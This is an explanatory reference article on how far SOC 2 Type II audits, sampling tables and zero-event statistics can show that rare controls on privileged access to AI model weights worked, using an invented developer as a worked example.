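# What a SOC 2 Type II audit can establish about rare events such as access to AI model weights

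## What a Type II examination tests, and which weight-access events are rare

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) audit report gives an independent accounting firm's opinion on how an organisation protects the computer systems it runs for other people. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the format. Its *System and Organization Controls* describes SOC as a suite of services that certified accountants may provide, with reports that help customers weigh the risks of outsourcing. Cloud hosts and software companies routinely buy SOC 2 reports. AI developers buy them too, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists SOC 2 Type II audits among the checks on the company's security.

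The organisation under examination commissions the work. It writes a description of its system, lists its controls (specific safeguards, such as requiring two people to approve access to a file) and signs an assertion that all of this is accurate. The accounting firm, known as the service auditor, then examines the description and controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria and signs the opinion. The criteria fall under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Criterion CC6.1, for example, calls for access restrictions over "protected information assets", and CC7.4 calls for a defined response to security incidents. The criteria describe outcomes, and none of the security criteria mentions model weights or two-person approval, so the organisation chooses the controls it thinks will satisfy each criterion and the auditor judges the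 choice.

In these reports, "reasonable assurance" applies to both the auditor's opinion and the organisation's controls. The auditor seeks high but not absolute confidence that its opinion is right in all material respects. The controls should give reasonable assurance that the organisation will keep its security commitments. The auditor's opinion can therefore be right even if the organisation suffers a breach. Auditors also include a standard caveat about human error and "the circumvention of controls", and circumvention is the more important of the two for weight theft.

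### Type I and Type II

A Type I report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period. The Type II report also describes the auditor's tests and their results. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* (2022), a control is suitably designed if it would achieve its purpose when operated as intended, and it operates effectively if people or machines apply it consistently. Schellman, an audit firm, says the period usually ranges from 3 months, often for a first report, to 12 months for an organisation that renews every year.

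A Type I report on the website of METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI systems, shows how much the missing part matters. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* covers the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, as of 1 August 2025, and the firm Insight Assurance signed it on 16 December 2025. The platform is for testing models, so the report is more useful here for its form than as a case of weight security.

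Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed to meet the security criteria "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The controls include a quarterly review of who has access to what, a test of the incident response plan at least once a year, and a checklist for cutting off departing staff, which must happen within three days according to the description. These are sensible designs, but the report lists each control next to its criterion without any tests or results. A reader therefore cannot learn from it whether anyone carried out the spring 2025 access review, or whether the last person to leave lost access within three days. An organisation could adopt a quarterly review in July and receive a clean Type I opinion as of 1 August, before the first review fell due.

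Two other limits in METR's report would remain even if the report were a Type II. One is that the examination excluded Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts METR's platform. The auditor assumed that Amazon guards the data centres and destroys old storage hardware properly. AI developers also keep weights on other companies' machines. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weight security is at most as good as that of its compute providers. The post's conclusion about Anthropic depends on how one reads the company's policy, but its premise about providers seems hard to dispute. It means that a SOC 2 report that excludes the data centre operator leaves one of the routes to the weights unexamined.

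The organisation also limits what the examination covers by drawing the system boundary. METR put its production platform inside the boundary and its developer sandboxes outside. An AI developer would similarly choose whether to include the research clusters where staff handle unreleased weights. If it leaves them out, the auditor has no reason to examine them.

Outsiders can rarely check such choices. METR's report includes a standard paragraph restricting its use to METR, its users, its business partners and informed regulators. Organisations that want a report for the general public can commission a SOC 3 report, which the Journal of Accountancy described in 2011 as containing management's assertion, a short description of the system and the accountant's report. The auditor's tests and their results appear only in the SOC 2 report. For most developers, the public therefore knows that an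 audit took place but little about what the auditor tested.

### What weights are and how people and machines reach them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on defending AI data centres against nation states, described them in a talk (*Security*, 2025) as massive matrices that were mostly in data centres, though some were still on researchers' laptops at the time. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. Outsiders use a closed model by sending requests through a controlled interface and receiving answers, without ever getting the file (RUSI, 2026).

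A thief who takes weights takes a copy, so the developer still has the original, may not notice the theft, and cannot recall the copy. The thief can also change the copy. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards". *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a similar permanent loss of control when a developer publishes weights on purpose.

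An incident at Anthropic shows how misuse of the interface differs from theft of the weights. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of it in April 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, reports that the company contained the access within 90 minutes of finding out and that nobody took weights. That is a good response time when the remedy is to shut off access, but it might not have helped at all if the contractors had already taken the weights.

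Whenever a server starts up to answer users' requests, it loads the model weights from storage into its chips' memory. In a large service, this happens around the clock with no person involved. People need the weight file itself much less often, perhaps to move a model to a new data centre or investigate a damaged copy. This reference uses *privileged weight access* to mean access by a person, outside normal automated use, that allows someone to read the weights or move them from where they are kept.

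Developers have been trying to make such access rarer. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page plans from October 2024 to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. Staff would instead get temporary access with the fewest permissions possible, after giving a justification, using a hardware authentication device and getting an employee's approval. Researchers would have tools that let them work without accessing the weights directly. This complicates auditing, because the better such a programme works, the fewer instances of access there are for an auditor to examine.

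### What developers currently say they do

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls on weights. A second employee must approve requests for access to "model weights and other sensitive resources". Staff log in with hardware keys from company-approved devices, and privileged cloud accounts require a fresh login every hour. Limits on outgoing bandwidth slow transfers of multi-terabyte files, and a central system collects logs and checks them for anomalies. A security blogger's reading of the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), again finds ten controls, with the caveats on six redacted and no indication of which six.

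OpenAI's list is shorter. Its framework, released on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), protects unreleased weights with encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and "detailed logging". For access to model parameters through an interface, OpenAI commits to rate limits, monitoring and regular review, but says only that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged". Because "may" makes that monitoring and logging optional, it gives an auditor very little to test.

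Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead matches security levels to the danger of a model's capabilities, to prevent theft or unauthorised modification of weights. The April version raised the level for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

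The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collects practices from its member developers. It recommends requiring two or more privileged administrators to cooperate on any security-critical task, encrypting stored weights with a strong standard such as AES-256, logging user actions, and regularly testing incident response. It also recommends SOC 2 and SOC 3 as useful existing standards.

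There is broad agreement on requiring approval by more than one person, and encryption and logging recur. Public statements that a service auditor tested any of these controls on weights are harder to find. OpenAI cites its Type II audits without naming the controls they covered. Anthropic writes that it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type II and other frameworks, which describes the programme's design but leaves open what an auditor examined.

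Anthropic places nation states with novel attack methods and "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its current protections. It defines those insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request time-limited access. That covers nearly everyone whose name could appear in a log of privileged weight access. Requiring a second approver still makes it harder for an outsider to use one employee's stolen credentials, which is the benefit Anthropic claims for it. But even a perfect record of approvals would be evidence about a control that, by Anthropic's own account, is not enough to protect against a determined insider.

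### On demand, on schedule, and unwanted

Auditors call each occasion on which a control ran an *operation*, and the full list of operations in the period the *population*. Whether weight access is "rare" depends on which control's operations are counted. Suppose an engineer at a company with controls like Anthropic's spends an eight-hour day copying one model to a new data centre. The approval control runs once, the hourly login runs about eight times, and the bandwidth limit applies to every packet that leaves. The logging system may write thousands of lines. An auditor would therefore have only one operation of the approval control to test from that day, but many of the logging control.

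A broadly worded control can also cause an audit to miss rare events. If a company uses a single approval control for weights "and other sensitive resources", the population might include thousands of requests, only a handful of them for weights. An auditor who tests a random selection could easily never see a weight request. If the control covers only weights, the population is tiny and every item in it is relevant.

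Events that trigger controls on weights follow three patterns, apart from the constant automated traffic.

Some events happen on demand, so nobody can say in advance how many an audit period will contain. The main example is privileged access to model weights, and another is the removal of a departing employee's access. A low count may mean that the company is strict or that there was little need for these events during the period.

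Other events happen on a schedule. *Key rotation* means replacing a cryptographic key, here the one that encrypts the weights, with a new one. If the policy calls for quarterly rotation, a 12-month period should contain four rotations, so the auditor can tell if one is missing. Four is still a small number, and a shorter period would contain fewer. A three-month examination would normally include one quarterly rotation, and it might not include an annual test of the incident response plan.

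Other rare events are unwanted, such as the theft of weights. In its June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classes unauthorised exfiltration of weights as a "critical safety incident". Controls for such events are triggered only when something goes wrong. Anthropic's 2024 plans, for example, include fake model weights as bait for intruders, which no one will touch in a year without intrusions. A plan for responding to stolen weights may likewise go unused for the whole period, and auditors have their own conventions for reporting this.

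### An invented example

The later sections all use the following example. It is invented, and the figures come from no real developer. An AI developer undergoes a Type II examination over a 12-month period. Its system description includes the storage that holds its model weights, and the records for the period show these events:

| Event | Pattern | Control | Count in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
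| Privileged weight access | On demand | A second employee approves each request before access begins | 9 |
| Rotation of the key that encrypts the weights | Scheduled, quarterly | The security team replaces the key and retires the old one | 4 |
| Incident involving weights | Unwanted | The response team carries out the incident response plan | 0 |
| Automated load by a server | Constant | The storage system releases weights only to approved servers | Millions |

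The control on automated loads is an *automated control*, meaning that software enforces it each time without human judgement. The approval control depends on a person who reads the request and could refuse it, and the incident plan depends on people who may never have used it. If the developer had chosen a three-month period for a first report and events had occurred at the same rate, the auditor would have had one key rotation and two or three instances of privileged access to examine.

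## How auditors decide how many operations to test

In the invented example, the developer's records show nine approvals of privileged weight access and four key rotations. The service auditor must decide how many of each to inspect, and no binding standard sets the number. Auditors use professional judgement, usually starting from their firm's table of sample sizes. Most of these tables are based on AICPA guidance for financial audits, where controls typically protect against errors in the accounts.

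### Which rules bind the auditor

A SOC 2 examination falls under the AICPA's attestation standards, which apply when an accountant reports on something that another party is responsible for. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), AT-C section 105 applies to every attestation engagement, and AT-C section 205 adds the requirements for examinations. O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*, an outline of section 205, has separate headings for tests of controls, sampling and the reliability of information the client supplies.

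The AICPA's SOC 2 guide is an interpretive publication. Accountants must consider it when they plan their work, but its contents are recommendations. The AICPA's *Codification of Statements on Standards for Attestation Engagements* (2020) ranks such publications below two kinds of requirement. AICPA members must meet an unconditional requirement whenever it is relevant. They may depart from a "presumptively mandatory" requirement only in rare circumstances, and must document the reason and how other procedures achieved the same purpose.

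The other important guide is the AICPA's guide to audit sampling, written for financial audits. The current edition is Graham's *Audit Sampling* (2019). The opening chapter of the 2017 edition, the AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, states that words such as "typically" and "best practice" mark suggestions, not requirements.

SOC 2 auditors borrow from this material because the attestation standards leave gaps. The Journal of Accountancy calls this "not ideal" and says it may lead to inconsistent practice. But there is a good argument for it, since an examination should provide the same reasonable assurance as a financial audit. The AICPA has proposed bringing section 205 closer to the audit rules on risk and evidence, but the change would apply only to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

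Two further documents do not bind SOC 2 auditors and are useful only for comparison. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of US public companies. It explains the reasoning behind sample sizes more fully than most audit firms do. The *Thematic Review* (2023) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, compares the sampling methods of seven large firms.

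### From the control to a conclusion

The auditor first defines the control and what counts as a deviation from it. At the invented developer, a second employee must approve each request before access begins, so an approval that arrives an hour after access began is a deviation, even if the work was legitimate. The PCAOB makes the same point about payments, which may be proper even when there is no evidence of approval. The wording of the test matters because an auditor who checks only that each request has a second person's name on it would pass the late approval.

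Next, the auditor obtains the population, which is the list of all the events. Strike Graph's *SOC 2 Type 2 population and sampling guide*, a help page from a compliance software company, tells clients to supply this list first and provide individual records only after the auditor selects them. The client must generate the list after the audit period ends, so that it covers every day, and show the filters used to produce it. An export of only approved requests, for example, would leave out anyone who got access without asking.

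The auditor then sets the tolerable deviation rate. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when other tests also provide assurance. These percentages work well for populations of thousands of operations, but not for very small ones. One deviation in nine operations is 11%, and one in four is 25%, so a single deviation in either population would exceed a tolerable rate of 5% or 10%.

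Sample size also depends on how many deviations the auditor expects and how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor will accept. A sample can make a control look better or worse than it is. The AICPA chapter treats overrating a control as the more serious error because it can lead to a wrong opinion, while underrating one usually leads to extra work that exposes the mistake.

There are several ways to pick the items. Linford & Co, an audit firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, lists four:

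- random selection, usually with a number generator
- systematic selection, such as every tenth item
- haphazard selection, where the auditor picks by hand and tries to avoid bias
- block selection, such as the five most recent events

The PCAOB wants every item to have a chance of selection, and ideally auditors would sample from the whole period. Testing only the five most recent events would not satisfy this. People who select haphazardly may instead favour records that are easy to find. In several audits, the FRC found that staff had recorded their selection as random when they had picked haphazardly.

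For each selected approval, the auditor might compare the times of the request, the approval and the start of access, and check that someone other than the requester approved it. Linford & Co says explicitly that asking staff whether they follow the procedure is not enough for every control. If a record is missing and no alternative check is possible, the PCAOB would ordinarily have the auditor count the item as a deviation.

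Finally, the auditor either reaches a conclusion or tests more items. Linford & Co gives the example of a company whose 389 employees must all attend security training. The auditor checks 25 of them and expects no deviations. If one person missed the training, the auditor expands the sample to 40, and if a second person missed it, to 60. After a third, the auditor stops and concludes that the control did not operate effectively.

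Under this procedure, a control can pass with two deviations in 60 items. In the PCAOB's stricter example, 60 items without a deviation support a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, but two or more deviations may be too many. The two examples are consistent only if Linford & Co accepts a higher tolerable rate. A reader who learns that a control "passed" therefore needs to know what rate the auditor tolerated.

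When a control operates only a few times, Linford & Co treats any deviation as a failure. For a monthly control, for example, the firm tests three months, and all three must pass. Auditors should also ask why a deviation happened. The PCAOB distinguishes mistakes and carelessness from deliberate irregularities, which call for a broader check for other problems. For model weights, one engineer who deliberately bypassed approval would be more worrying than several who got approval late.

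### Published sample sizes

The AICPA guide's statistical tables are of little use for controls that rarely operate. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces one of them and notes that it assumes a large population. The guide has a separate table for small populations, and the FRC quotes that table's figures alongside the range it found at the seven firms.

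Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to auditors, also publishes figures that it calls the usual guidance for testing internal controls. *Understanding Your SOC 1 Report* (Kirkpatrick, 2018) describes the practice of the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice for SOC 1, the related report on controls that affect customers' financial statements. The firm generally tests 10% of the population, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 30, but its own example is a sample of 30 from a population of 100, where the 10% rule would give 10. A practitioner's comment on Audit Assistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?* is the weakest of these sources but the only one with a figure for annual controls, which is one out of one.

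| Source | Quarterly (4 a year) | Monthly (12) | Weekly (52) | Daily (about 250) | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPA guide, from the FRC | 2 | 2–4 | 5–9 | – | – |
| Seven firms, from the FRC | 1–3 | 2–4 | 4–11 | – | 10–60 |
| Linford & Co, no deviations expected | – | 3 | – | – | 25 |
| Strike Graph, moderate / high risk | – | 2 / 3 | 8 / 10 | – | 45 / 60 |
| Wolters Kluwer | – | 2 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
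| Kirkpatrick, calculated from the 10% rule | 3 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Comment on Audit Assistant | 2 | 2–4 | 10 | 20–40 | 25–60 |

The figures for monthly controls are very close to one another, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because many of them have the same origin. Of the seven firms in the FRC review, three rely mainly on the AICPA guide for testing controls, three combine it with another statistical model, and one uses no statistical model. Some firms struggled at first to explain how they had derived their methods from the underlying statistics, partly because the original work was decades old.

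### Why rarer controls get smaller samples

Auditors test fewer operations of rarer controls partly because a small sample can still cover a larger share of the population. Two operations of a quarterly control are half of the year's population, while 25 operations out of 10,000 are 0.25%. A control that runs four times a year also has only four opportunities to fail.

A small sample is also easier to defend in a financial audit because the auditor can draw on other evidence. Financial auditors test a control partly to decide how much other work to do. If a monthly reconciliation looks unreliable, they can check more of the account balances directly. The FRC describes tests of controls as one of several sources of the evidence an auditor needs.

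A SOC 2 auditor has less other evidence to rely on than a financial auditor, because the opinion is about the controls themselves. The auditor can examine related controls, such as logging, but can't check for theft the way a financial auditor can recount money, because a theft leaves the original weights in place.

How often a control runs is also a poor guide to how much its failure matters. A frequency-based table gives the same sample size for a monthly reconciliation and for an approval control that protects model weights and runs about once a month. A company can usually correct a missed reconciliation the following month, but it cannot undo a theft of the weights that a missed approval allowed.

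Wolters Kluwer publishes its table to criticise it, and calculates that testing two months of a monthly control leaves an 83% chance of missing a single failure. The company has an interest in this argument, but its examples are plausible. In one, two directors must approve every large payment, but an urgent payment goes through with one signature. Approval of weight access seems vulnerable to the same excuse. A request at 2 a.m. during an outage is the most likely to skip the second approver, but a random sample is no more likely to include it than a routine request.

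Auditors are meant to correct for this by assessing risk and obtaining more evidence for controls that address greater risks. Under the proposed revision of section 205, they would assess a control's risk by looking at its underlying objective, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). The approval control's objective is presumably to keep anyone from reading or moving the weights without authorisation, which points to a high risk no matter how rarely the control runs.

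The published tables increase the sample only slightly for high-risk controls. Strike Graph raises it from two to three for a high-risk control that runs monthly, and from three to five for one that runs 25 times a year. The FRC found that three firms list factors that should prompt a larger sample, but not all firms say how much larger. Where firms allow judgement, their staff may use it to go above the minimum but not below.

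A more effective response is to test every operation instead of a sample, which the guidance already allows. The AICPA chapter describes an auditor who examines every transaction above $25,000, or every one with an unusual characteristic, and treats the rest separately. Its example of an unusual characteristic is a payment that requires two signatures. The PCAOB says that if the cost of examining everything does not justify accepting the uncertainty of a sample, the only alternative is to examine everything. It adds that this is seldom the case, which is true of financial data with thousands of entries. With nine approvals, testing them all would probably add a few hours of work.

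Testing every approval would remove the risk of picking the wrong three, but some uncertainty would remain. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a problem, either because it was the wrong procedure or because the auditor failed to recognise what a document showed.

### The tables applied to the invented developer

The nine approvals fall between the quarterly and monthly columns. An auditor who used the monthly column would test between two and four of them, leaving five to seven unexamined. KirkpatrickPrice's minimum would be three. For the four key rotations, the AICPA guide suggests testing two, and the seven UK firms would test between one and three. There were no incidents to sample. For the millions of automated loads, Strike Graph says one item is typically enough, because software applies the same rule each time.

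These numbers apply when weights have their own approval control. If a single control covered 1,000 requests a year for all sensitive resources, including nine requests for weights, a random sample of 25 would contain no weight requests about 80% of the time. Even a sample of 60, the largest in the table, would contain none about 57% of the time. The auditor could avoid this by separating out the nine weight requests and testing all of them.

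A shorter examination period can make the coverage look better. In a three-month examination with two or three approvals and one rotation, even a small sample might include every operation, but the auditor would have seen none from the other nine months of the year.

The report may not make any of this clear. Under an older PCAOB rule for reports on service organisations, the auditor had to state whether the tests covered a sample or the whole population, but did not have to give the population's size. A reader could learn that the auditor had sampled the approvals without learning whether there were nine or 1,000 in total.

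### Template audits and the AICPA's response

This assumes that the auditor thinks about each client's risks. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reported concerns that some do not. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools for SOC examinations, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Because most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the opinion, some have built networks of firms, often small ones, to sign it. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from such a firm would be identical except for the client's logo.

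The critics in the article work at established firms that compete with this model, so they have a commercial interest in the complaint. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. The tools could also help with rare events, because software that pulls records directly from a client's systems makes it easier to test every operation. But firms may instead use the time saved to sign more reports. The article advises organisations to ask about sampling procedures before they hire an auditor, and warns that auditors who rush may rely too heavily on what the client tells them.

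The AICPA followed in May with its *Reviewer Alert* (2026) for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. It lists the item as a risk factor related to engagement hours. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the alert warns that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other signs of trouble, reviewers may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners to look for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

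When these match because the firm did not respond to each client's risks, the engagements are "nonconforming", meaning the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may then have to change its quality management or have an outsider review its completed work. AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early on, starting 1 June. Subject matter experts also recheck some reviewers' conclusions. The AICPA is exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that could give participating firms a badge of quality.

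Two clients with similar quarterly controls could both reasonably get a sample of two, so identical sample sizes do not prove that an auditor was careless. It is more suspicious when an auditor gives an AI developer's approvals for access to model weights the same risk rating, number of tests and wording as a payroll company's routine approvals.

The AICPA is also revising the criteria for SOC 2 reports, and comments on the draft are due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A second proposal covers how organisations describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Auditors would still use their judgement to choose sample sizes under the attestation standards. Peer reviewers can catch a firm that copies its risk assessments from one client to the next by comparing them,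 but a firm that writes a new one for each client would probably pass, even if it still tests only three of nine approvals for access to model weights.

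## What a clean sample proves when there are few events

Suppose the service auditor tests three of the nine approvals at the invented developer and finds no deviations. That result is evidence about how many of the past year's nine accesses lacked proper approval, and about how likely the approval process is to fail next year. These two questions need different calculations, and with so few events the answers differ widely.

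*Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018) uses a coin to show that estimating a rate is a different task from working out how many events occurred. A fair coin lands heads at a rate of 50%, but a particular set of 20 tosses could easily produce eight heads or thirteen.

The calculations below assume that the list of accesses is complete and that the auditor recognises a deviation on seeing it.

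### Deviations in the year that has ended

Suppose one of the nine accesses lacked approval. The first record the auditor picks at random has an 8/9 chance of being one of the eight approved ones. If it is, the second has a 7/8 chance of being approved, and if that one is too, the third has a 6/7 chance. Multiplying these gives 6/9, so the auditor misses the unapproved access 67% of the time. If two accesses lacked approval, the calculation is 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7, and the auditor misses both 42% of the time.

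The general version is the hypergeometric formula, which divides the number of possible samples without a deviation by the total number of possible samples. For example, if one of nine records contains a deviation, 56 of the 84 possible samples of three records miss it, a chance of two in three. The table gives the chance that a random sample contains no deviation.

| Deviations among the nine | 2 tested | 3 tested | 4 tested | 6 tested | 9 tested |
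|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 67% | 56% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 58% | 42% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 42% | 24% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 28% | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The PCAOB mentions that auditors might use a 5% to 10% risk of overrating a control. A 10% risk is the same as 90% confidence, as the AICPA chapter explains. At that level, a clean sample rules out any number of deviations that would have produced it less than 10% of the time. With five deviations among the nine accesses, a sample of three would have been clean only 5% of the time, but with four it would have been clean 12% of the time. A clean sample of three therefore rules out five or more deviations but not four, so approval could have failed in four of the nine accesses, or 44%.

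If two or more of the nine records are deviations, an auditor who tests six at random has at most about an 8% chance of missing them all. If there is only one deviation, even an auditor who tests eight has an 11% chance of missing it. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* recommends calculating the sample size for a range of plausible error rates and using the largest. If a single unapproved access is plausible and would matter, that means testing all nine records.

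### The failure rate of the process

If the auditor tests all nine approvals and finds them in order, there were no deviations that year. This does not show that the approval process never fails, because a process that failed at random one time in ten would still have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of producing nine good approvals in a row.

Suppose each approval has the same chance *p* of failing, and failures are independent. The chance of *n* clean operations in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate, which is 28% for nine operations. At that rate, nine clean operations in a row would happen only 5% of the time. A higher rate is hard to reconcile with the record, but any lower rate remains possible.

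This calculation is well known in medicine from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of its examples, retold by Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, is a new contrast agent for radiology. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the 167 patients who received the new one had that reaction. By the rule of three, when there are no events in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is roughly 3/*n*. Here it is 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's rate, so the clean record could not show that the new agent was as safe.

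The shortcut works well for large numbers and badly for a handful. For four key rotations it gives 75%, when the exact limit is 53%, and for one annual test it gives an impossible 300%. The exact limits are:

| Clean operations | 90% upper limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 54% | 63% |
| 4 | 44% | 53% |
| 9 | 23% | 28% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 299 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

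The row for 60 operations matches the PCAOB's example for a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean operations. At nine a year, that would take about 33 years, far longer than any developer is likely to keep the same approval process.

The 90% upper limit on a control's underlying deviation rate is 8.8% after 25 clean items from a large population, and 23% after nine clean approvals. But nine clean approvals out of nine are stronger evidence about the past, because they leave no room for deviations, while 25 clean items from a population of 10,000 leave room for nearly 900. In a large population, calculating the limit for the underlying rate or for past deviations gives almost the same percentage, so auditors seldom need to choose between them. The PCAOB says of tests of account balances that population size has virtually no effect on the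 sample unless the population is very small. Privileged weight access is a very small population, so the choice does affect the result.

The 28% is an upper limit and should not be used as an estimate. The failure rate that best fits nine clean approvals is zero, and a careful developer's true rate is probably much closer to zero than to 28%. Winkler and colleagues show how treating such a limit as an estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the test's false-positive rate was set at the upper limit given by the rule of three, and 5.3% if it was set at the paper's best estimate. The cautious assumption therefore made the positive result look less serious. A developer could make the same mistake with the first alarm from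 its bait weights, if it assumed the highest false-alarm rate consistent with a history without alarms.

According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining limits compounds their pessimism, so an analyst who multiplies the limits for several controls gets a more pessimistic estimate than 95% confidence implies.

### What a clean year means for the next one

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with systems that must almost never fail. Civil aircraft were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics to examine what failure-free testing can show about such a requirement. In this approach, an observer states how likely each failure rate seems before testing (the prior) and updates those probabilities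 with the data. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, a period without failure gives only a 50:50 chance of another equally long, so it would take a billion failure-free hours of testing to get even odds of a billion more.

Counting approvals instead of hours gives nearly the same result. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the next approval is clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Littlewood and Strigini apply this formula to software development methods that have succeeded every time so far. After nine clean approvals, the chance that the tenth is clean is 10/11, or 91%. If it is, the chance for the eleventh rises to 11/12, and so on. The chance that all nine of next year's approvals are clean is the product of these fractions, 10/19, or 53%.

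So a complete test can establish whether there were deviations last year, but someone who knows nothing else about the developer would still face close to even odds of one next year. A deviation is less likely over a shorter period. With about two accesses a quarter, the chance of a clean next quarter is 83%. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) develops a similar idea for self-driving cars, where the aim is moderate confidence about the early phases of operation, and limited operation without mishap adds to that confidence. A customer could likewise rely on a clean result for a few months and then ask for newer records.

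### What prior knowledge adds

Hardly anyone would think a 90% failure rate as likely as a 1% rate before looking at the records. Winkler and colleagues criticise supposedly neutral priors for this reason, since the common ones put half the probability on rates above 50%. These priors also give different results when there are few trials and no events. For nine clean approvals, treating all rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 26%, while the Jeffreys prior, which is also standard and no more or less objective, gives 19%.

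They recommend using what is already known about the risk. In the contrast agent example, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the new agent's risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% without that prior knowledge.

An auditor who has seen many approval systems could do the same. Suppose the auditor's experience is worth one failure in 100 operations, which gives a 95% limit of 3.0% before the auditor looks at any of the developer's records. Nine clean approvals lower it to 2.7%. Nearly all of the improvement from 28% to 2.7% comes from the auditor's experience elsewhere, which could be misleading if the developer is unlike the auditor's other clients.

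Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with a system that should have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes that the system meets this target after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure must have put the chance at 46% before testing began.

A confident estimate also has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) imagines a 90% chance that a system's probability of failure is one in ten million and a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. The overall probability of failure is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance of the higher figure.

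The same reasoning gives the best argument for small samples. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that software blocks every unapproved access. The other 10% is the chance that staff get approval only out of habit and skip it one time in five. Nine clean approvals reduce that chance from 10% to about 1.5%. If staff would skip approval only one time in 20, the same nine approvals reduce it to about 6.5%. Nine clean records are therefore decent evidence against a process that fails often, but weak evidence against one that fails occasionally.

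### Pooling several years

A developer that has renewed its SOC 2 report for years could combine the results. Five clean years at nine accesses a year make 45 clean operations, which lowers the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 28% to 6.4%. This assumes that the rate stayed the same, but an AI developer's staff, storage systems and the value of its weights may all have changed substantially in five years.

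*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a way to give old evidence about self-driving cars partial weight, since counting it in full or ignoring it would be crude. In its example, a car has driven in winter without failure and now drives in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The paper calculates the lowest confidence in the safety claim that is consistent with such beliefs. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises that confidence from about 84% to 90%, the same increase as adding about 120 clean summer ones.

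That exchange rate depends on the example's assumptions, so it would be wrong to apply it to weight access, but some discount for older approvals seems right. If an assessor counted each approval from the four earlier years as half, the 45 operations would count as 27, and the limit would rise from 6.4% to 10.5%.

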